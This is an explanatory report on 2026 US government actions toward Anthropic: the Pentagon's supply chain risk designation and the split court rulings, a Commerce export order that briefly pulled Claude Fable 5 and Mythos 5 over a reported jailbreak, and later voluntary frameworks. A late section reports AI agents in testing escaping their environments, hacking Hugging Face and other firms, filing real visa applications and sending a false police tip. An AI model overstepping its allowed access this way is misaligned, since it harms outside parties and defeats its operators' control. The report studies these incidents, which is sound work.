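A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from another supplier. The Pentagon went further in early 2026, declaring Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Two federal courts then disagreed about whether that was legal. In August, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that officials had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one that a separate order against the company was a reasonable precaution (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

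### From a contract clause to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which court papers call the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov on looser terms than ordinary customers get. According to the federal court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 those terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks its target and fires without a human decision. Both limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

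In autumn 2025 the two sides began to discuss putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. Officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits, and the dispute then moved quickly:

- **9 January 2026:** Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
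- **24 February:** Hegseth met Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.
- **26 February:** Amodei refused in public, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.
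- **27 February:** At 3:47 p.m., before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed formal designations under two different laws.
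- **4 March:** Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the Pentagon, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract: "I think we are very close here."
- **5 March:** The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

Agencies that were not involved in the dispute had already obeyed the president. The Treasury stopped using Claude, the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it.

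### What OpenAI accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Its contract allows "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had refused. OpenAI says it has the same two red lines as Anthropic, and a third against automating high-stakes decisions about people. But the contract extracts it published bar the model from directing autonomous weapons by itself only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI said the contract fixed those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen them. In early March, after critics objected that lawful surveillance can still be very broad, the two sides added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

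Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses even where the law allows them. OpenAI mostly had the Pentagon promise to follow existing law. As further safeguards, it delivers the model through the cloud, controls its own safety filters and keeps security-cleared employees involved. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called these safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that reached the press and is described by the Northern District of California, though Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI.

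OpenAI's arrangement avoids a public dispute over who is in charge. It also leaves OpenAI able to make its model refuse a request, the ability that later troubled the judges who ruled against Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon first argues that elected leaders and their appointees decide what the armed forces do within the limits of the law. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael told the Northern District of California that, in a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. An officer facing an incoming missile could hardly wait for the company to answer. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

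A military operation abroad in January added to the distrust. Press reports in the court record identify it as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Michael said an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify any interference by the company.

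The government's remaining argument was that a developer that disapproved of military policy might train its objections into the next version of its model without the customer noticing, because nobody can list every situation in which a trained model will refuse an instruction. Michael at first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. He dropped that claim within a week, and by the summer the government's lawyers were relying on the danger of a "poisoned" update. They also conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so their argument depended entirely on their distrust of the company.

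Even if Anthropic is honest, the military has reason to worry about Claude's reliability, because commanders have to know in advance what a system will do, and a principled refusal in the middle of a battle can do as much harm as sabotage. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of weapons and command systems, but it gives little support for excluding it from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

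### Anthropic's case

Anthropic responded to the charge that it was seizing a veto by saying the Pentagon could switch suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so. He publicly accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and objected only to two uses of Claude. His reasons were partly technical. He thought Claude was too unreliable to decide whom to kill. He also thought that legislators had not written surveillance law with AI in mind, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended.

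Anthropic also denied having the powers that officials feared. It presented evidence, which the government did not rebut in the Northern District of California, that a Claude model does not change once the military has installed it, and that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also test each new version before approving it. In Claude Gov, the two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. This evidence is stronger against the fear of a sudden shutdown than the fear of a sabotaged update, because tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions. However, the government produced no evidence that its tests would fail.

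Officials' conduct supported Anthropic. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the military needed Claude. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. A government can need a product while distrusting its maker, but it would be odd to tell a company that a new contract was "very close" one day after formally finding that the company might sabotage military systems.

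Finally, Anthropic argued that officials had punished it for speaking. The claim was hard to deny given the wording of Michael's four-page memo, which contained the government's whole rationale in Lin's case. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press".

### Two laws on supply chain risk

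Hegseth's two designations rested on separate statutes. According to Lawfare, Congress enacted the older one in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service had compromised the Pentagon's classified networks with malware on a USB drive. The newer one, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to agencies across the government.

| | 2011 law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. 4713) |
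|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology more broadly |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not required by the statute | Required, unless an urgent national security interest justifies delay |
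| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation struck down, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Both laws require an official to find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law applies to a contractor's private business, as Just Security and Thompson both pointed out about the 2011 law. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that the Justice Department accepted in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

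Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress allowed only the D.C. Circuit to hear challenges to exclusions under the 2018 law.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. Although Hegseth had never withdrawn his ban on all business with Anthropic, the government's lawyers did not defend it and conceded that no statute authorised it.

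In the Northern District of California, the argument over the 2011 law was about what conduct makes a supplier an adversary. Lin read the law as aimed at covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its position openly while negotiating a contract. If a stubborn supplier counted as an adversary, she reasoned, the law would put no real limit on the secretary. Officials had also skipped the law's safeguards. The record contained no evidence that they had considered less intrusive measures. Pentagon regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating with the company at the time, wrote the assessment instead.

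For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and that those actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking. The government could still win by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had said nothing, but it did not persuade Lin. Anthropic had worked under the same limits for two years and had received high security clearances. Officials first mentioned a supply chain risk after the dispute became public, and they announced the penalties the day after Amodei's refusal.

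Courts give the government more latitude over speech when it acts as an employer or a customer than when it governs. Lin held that a ban across every agency and a boycott by contractors went well beyond a customer's decision, and that Anthropic would win even under the more lenient standard.

She also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply before the penalty, because officials had not shown there was an emergency. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a firm the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. A reply would have been useful because Michael's memo relied on a mistaken belief about what Anthropic could do to a model already in use.

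Anthropic failed on one claim, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. The same kind of claim had succeeded against President Truman in the steel case of 1952, but Lin found that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly exceeded his powers. Her ruling also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

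The designation under the 2018 law stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it. According to MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military buys AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

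Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. Anthropic had argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" showed that Congress was concerned with hostile acts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority replied that "manipulate" does not always imply a bad motive, and that the law addresses what a supplier does to a product's function, not why. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so in the majority's view it manipulates how Claude works. RedState quotes Katsas as calling this a "certainty" rather than a risk, while accepting that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions".

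The D.C. Circuit relied on two pieces of evidence that Lin had found weak. Katsas wrote that Claude's restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. According to Lin, the incident the government repeatedly cited involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also said the January operation involved a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage".

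The D.C. Circuit gave the same events more weight partly because of its standard of review. The law firm Steptoe notes in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The majority then rejected the constitutional claims, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for advocating AI regulation, and that prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough.

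Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe, she thought the 2018 law required the same kind of malicious intent as the 2011 law. She believed Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage and was not thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. MeriTalk quotes her on the choice a contractor would now face: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

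### Can both rulings be right?

The two rulings can be reconciled as readings of different statutes. Congress wrote "an adversary" in the 2011 law and "any person" in the 2018 law, and judges normally assume that such a change is deliberate. The majority did not dispute Lin's view that the 2011 law requires a bad motive.

Henderson's reading of "manipulate" is more persuasive, however. A general word at the end of a list usually takes its meaning from the words before it, and here those words describe sabotage, malicious code and the extraction of data. Frazier similarly complains in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words supported a different meaning. The majority's reading is also far too broad. Every leading AI firm trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading OpenAI manipulates its models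 too. The D.C. Circuit itself mentions that Claude will not help to make biological or nuclear weapons. A supplier's only protection is then the requirement that the secretary find its exclusion necessary, and the majority reviewed that finding with great deference. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that agencies could use the law against any domestic firm whose restrictions conflict with their needs.

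The findings about free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin judged a whole campaign, including the two social media posts and the boycott, while the D.C. Circuit judged only the exclusion from Pentagon work. Officials might well have excluded a company that refused their terms in silence, even if they would not have tried to ruin it. But the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without calling its maker a security risk. Choosing that label, in the same week as the posts, looks more like the punishment Lin described.

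### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with earlier cases and with Lin's decision.

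A week later, 17 former national security officials from administrations of both parties filed a brief in support. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they believed Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it. They also feared that AI firms would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation.

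In a brief supporting the Pentagon, a Trump-aligned group used Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI against the company (Foretek, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, 2026). On 18 November, the government told the court that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need a rehearing by all the judges (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

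By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that it probably would. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The exclusion remains in force until the court acts.

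### Could the government have forced Anthropic to comply?

Hegseth's other threat in February, the Defense Production Act, would have worked in the opposite way, by making Anthropic serve the military instead of shutting it out. The act gives the president several powers that could reach an AI firm:

- **Priority:** The government can require a company to accept an order for national defence and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.
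- **Allocation:** The president can direct how companies distribute materials, services and facilities, and can attach conditions.
- **Information:** Officials can demand the records and reports they need to administer the act. President Biden's 2023 order on safety tests rested on this power.

If Anthropic had too little computing capacity for all its customers, the government could use a priority order to have the Pentagon served first. But the Pentagon wanted Claude on different terms, and it is doubtful that "priority" covers that. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the customer will not meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy is a regular term, and that it has never sold Claude to anybody without the two limits.

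The government could reasonably have replied that Anthropic had already written special terms for the military, which suggests that the terms are negotiable and not part of the product. Officials might also have turned to the allocation power, which lets the president attach conditions. Courts have not settled how far either power extends to a company's software license terms.

Much would depend on what the order told Anthropic to do. The limits in Claude Gov were purely contractual, so an order could have cancelled them without changing the model. An order to retrain Claude would go further, like the FBI's demand of Apple in 2016, and Anthropic would probably argue that the government was compelling speech. The government would also have to trust retraining done by people it had just accused of being potential saboteurs.

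The act has a more basic weakness as a threat, because most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The extension in force when Hegseth met Amodei ran only to 30 September 2026, so any later order would require another renewal.

Hegseth never issued such an order, and excluding Anthropic was legally much easier. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' Pentagon work because Anthropic will not accept a contract term. Under Lin's injunction, it cannot enforce the wider boycott. But the boycott announcement, which Hegseth's own lawyers later declined to defend, did some harm before any judge could rule on it. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic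 estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

Whether the US government can compel an AI firm to cooperate remains untested. Trump threatened to use the "Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, but the company had already offered to. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic did not.

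## Who decides whether an AI model may be released?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone the same day. The order restricted who could use the models, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over what one customer could do with a model. No federal statute requires an AI firm to get permission before it releases a model. On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models that expressly did not authorise such a requirement.

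### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners who look for and repair flaws in important software.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and took effect immediately. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it could be sure of complying only by switching the models off for everyone, including Americans.

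The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic did not explain in either of its statements how the report reached the government.

Officials said little in public. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It obeyed the order but called it a misunderstanding. Anthropic later ran its own tests and found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the results in Amazon's report. If so, foreigners could already get from a Chinese firm anything the reported flaw gave them. Anthropic also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, and that routinely recalling models over one narrow flaw would halt nearly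 every release in the industry.

But Anthropic was judging its own product, and there is a reasonable case for the order. Only Fable 5's safeguards stood between the public and a model that, by Anthropic's account, exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. If one team had found a small gap in them, another might find a large one, and a pause is easier to undo than a cyberattack. That reasoning hardly applies to Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past. Withdrawing it also took a defensive tool away from the partners who were repairing software.

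On 26 June the US Commerce Department partly lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5, clearing the model for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Its letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, Fortune (2026) reported. On 30 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, lifted the controls on both models. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that he did this after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. According to Fortune, Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

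Anthropic also changed the product. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but the filter also stops more harmless coding requests, which an older model then answers instead. In addition, the company published four commitments to the government, some of which continued work it was already doing:

- Government testers get expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
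- Anthropic tells officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
- It works towards a shared, voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### How using a model can count as an export

The government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes from press reports of Lutnick's role that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over exports of dual-use technology. The legal argument would have four steps:

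1. The act lets Commerce require a licence for exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Companies can usually find out from published rules what needs one. Neither Fable 5 nor Mythos 5 had been under any export control.
2. Commerce can also write privately to a company to "inform" it that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. It has sent these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China.
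3. An export does not have to cross a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a deemed export. Without such a rule, a foreign buyer could avoid the controls by sending somebody to the United States to learn the technology.
4. A company that needs a licence and does not have one must stop. The letter therefore works as a ban until Commerce grants a licence or drops the requirement.

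Lutnick's letter of 30 June supports this account. As quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for either model, "including deemed export or deemed reexport".

Two of the steps are open to challenge. Just Security says the power to send private letters concerns weapons of mass destruction, but the reported worry about Fable 5 was hacking. The public does not know whether Commerce connected the two or used another provision. The deemed export rule also fits awkwardly, because customers who question Fable 5 receive answers, not the model's weights. To call that an export, Commerce has to treat use of the service as a transfer of the technology. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to prepare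 for that interpretation even where their software passes requests to a model automatically. The dispute ended in negotiation before a judge could decide either point.

Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The old encryption rules covered every company's products, but this order covered only two products from one company. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic because of its dispute with the Pentagon. Commerce could have answered that suspicion most easily by publishing its reasons for the order.

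### Early access under the June executive order

Trump's executive order of 2 June took a much gentler approach. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. An earlier draft specified 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order counts the 30 days back from the partners' access, not from public release as the law firm King & Spalding describes it, so the public could wait longer.

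The order requires agencies to build this channel, but developers don't have to use it. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. King & Spalding quotes a White House post saying that the administration was not conducting oversight of AI models, because "that level of government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

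These assurances gave Anthropic little protection ten days later. Section 3(c) stops officials from reading a licensing power into one part of the order, but section 5(a) preserves every power that agencies have under other laws, including export law. Commerce could therefore require a licence for Fable 5 without breaching the order. Under section 5(c), nobody can sue the government for failing to follow the order.

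Cooperating with the government did not protect Anthropic either. The company had worked with it on testing for nearly two years, and American officials and AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, later examined the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that another part had considered grounds for an emergency order.

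Anthropic blames part of the trouble on the lack of an agreed way to judge a jailbreak. It has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Google and Microsoft that rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy the method is to find. Such a scale could give officials a threshold for acting. But firms would be writing the standard the government judges them by, so officials would need to be able to check the scores independently.

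The White House reviewed the finished early-access framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). The White House did not publish the framework at the time, and a month later a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to do so (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the arrangement "voluntary in form", but after the June recall developers have good reason not to treat it as purely voluntary, because a month of early access is much less damaging than losing a product after launch. OpenAI gave officials a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, and the newsletter article *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls that preview "government-mandated". The executive order did not require it, and a White House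 official has denied that the administration approves releases. Officials may have pressed OpenAI informally, but the article does not identify a legal demand.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord that Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed with Trump at the White House on 29 September was also voluntary. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes the companies' commitments to work with "independent auditors" and to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The accord does not give auditors the power to stop a release if they find a problem with a model. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working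 with AI companies over regulating them.

Five days later Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who report to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reports that the group has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, the announcement does not specify the Force's authority or give it a role in enforcing the accord.

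### The agents that left their tests

Between the June order and the September accord, the public learned of several incidents involving AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped the closed environment of a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Another OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

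Several firms were slow to tell anyone. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI waited a month before emailing a general public inbox of the Australian government. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and only did so when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

In October, Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its own models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over the summer. The department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and the company did not notice until late September.

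These incidents did limited damage, but they exposed a weakness in the idea of a release veto. Commerce had acted in June because people might misuse a model after its release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face and applied for visas were still in testing, and nobody had told them to do either. A release veto would have come too late to prevent these actions. After the summer, the debate turned to what firms must report and how they control models during development.

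The Force initially took a hard line, saying on 9 October that disclosing and remedying such incidents was a national security obligation for all AI companies. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026), citing Axios, reports that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. The following week the Force put Michael in charge of designing a reporting process, and three federal agencies published voluntary guidance. The agencies defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that defeat its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. They also asked for reports of near-misses.

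Early in November Michael promised that the Force would soon set out all the laws that apply to AI firms. The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws* reports that he said the aim was public confidence, because otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that could "kill the industry". The Force then softened its approach. According to an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News, officials at a White House meeting on 12 November urged agencies to limit companies' liability for security incidents for the next 12 months, so that firms would be more willing to report them. Firms have reason to keep quiet, since a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. But limiting liability also reduces the pressure to prevent incidents.

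At the end of November, still no federal law clearly required firms to report these incidents, according to Fischer and Presta. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Similar laws in New York and Illinois, with a limit of 72 hours, take effect at the start of 2027. All three define a critical incident so narrowly that none of the breakouts clearly qualified. The federal law against hacking is not much help either, because prosecutors must prove that somebody intended the unauthorised access.

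| Measure | Whom it binds | Legal force | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce order, 12–30 June | Anthropic | Binding | Barred foreign users; in practice stopped all use |
| Executive order, 2 June | Federal agencies | Binding on agencies, voluntary for firms | None |
| White House accord, 29 September | Six signatory companies | None | None |
| Super Intelligence Force's reporting demand, 9 October | All AI companies, according to the Force | No penalty named | None |
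| California's reporting law | Frontier developers | Binding | None |

### A veto, or one improvised order?

The Fable 5 affair looks like a veto because hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product the day a single unpublished letter arrived. Commerce did not have to persuade a judge first, and Anthropic changed the product and made promises before Lutnick relented. The government's influence also outlasted the order. On 30 June, after the controls had ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which further domestic and foreign partners could get access to Mythos 5. This is consistent with CNBC's July report that the administration was dictating access.

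Export law gave the Commerce Department power only over foreigners' access. Americans lost access too because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals. A firm that had verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, though it would have lost its foreign customers and had to bar its foreign engineers from the product they worked on. The law firm Greenberg Traurig is already urging companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. If AI firms do so, the next such order may hurt them badly without taking a model off the American market.

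There is also good evidence that the government was improvising. The letter came three days after the launch of a model that officials had helped to test, and it contradicted what the White House had just said about oversight. The Commerce Department had earlier announced that it would rescind the Biden administration's broader AI export rule, calling it a burden on innovation. Just Security points out that without general safety rules, private one-off orders may be the only tool the department has.

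It is harder to show that the government then retreated. Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after 18 days, and Anthropic has since put a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, on general sale. But the administration later completed the early-access framework, with a secret threshold set by an intelligence agency, and kept all the powers it had used in June.

Firms decide when to release a model, but the government can stop foreigners from using it if officials are worried enough to accept the commercial damage. This power also affects models that the government never restricts, because a developer that has seen a rival lose its main product will want officials to be comfortable before a launch. If a firm declines to use the voluntary channel for a covered model and Commerce leaves the model alone, that will show that participation really is voluntary.

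Anthropic wants a formal veto to replace the improvised one. In its June statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. It has since shared a draft bill with members of Congress, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The June order would almost certainly have failed that test, at least on the evidence Anthropic describes. The threshold favours Anthropic, which wrote it, because no incident disclosed so far has done damage on that scale.

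On 30 November Amodei published a broader outline, which Common Dreams described in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under it, firms would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control.

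Trump opposes binding regulation, so Congress would probably have to override his veto to pass any such law. An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and in the new Congress the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory incident reporting could attract that much support, but he expects this to be much harder for a strong standalone AI bill.

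## Will governments take ownership of AI firms?

In 2026 the US government shut one AI firm out of military contracts, switched off its newest models for 18 days and persuaded six companies to accept outside auditors. It did this without owning a share in OpenAI or Anthropic. Two forecasts from 2024 differed on whether the government would go further and take ownership of AI firms.

### Two forecasts from 2024

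Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted that the US government would be running some kind of superintelligence project by 2027 or 2028. He thought that by 2027 AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher. Many copies might then make a decade's progress in a year or less, and produce superintelligence before 2030. He argued that a government that saw this coming would regard superintelligence as decisive for military power. It would not leave the work to start-ups that could not keep their secrets from Chinese spies, and would want a military chain of command over the result. Aschenbrenner expected the government's attitude to change suddenly, as in early 2020, when governments that had paid little attention to Covid took extreme measures within weeks.

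He did not think officials would necessarily buy the firms. The arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the cloud companies and the AI firms. The AI firms would join more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. His forecast is therefore mainly about who directs the work, and it could come true without nationalization.

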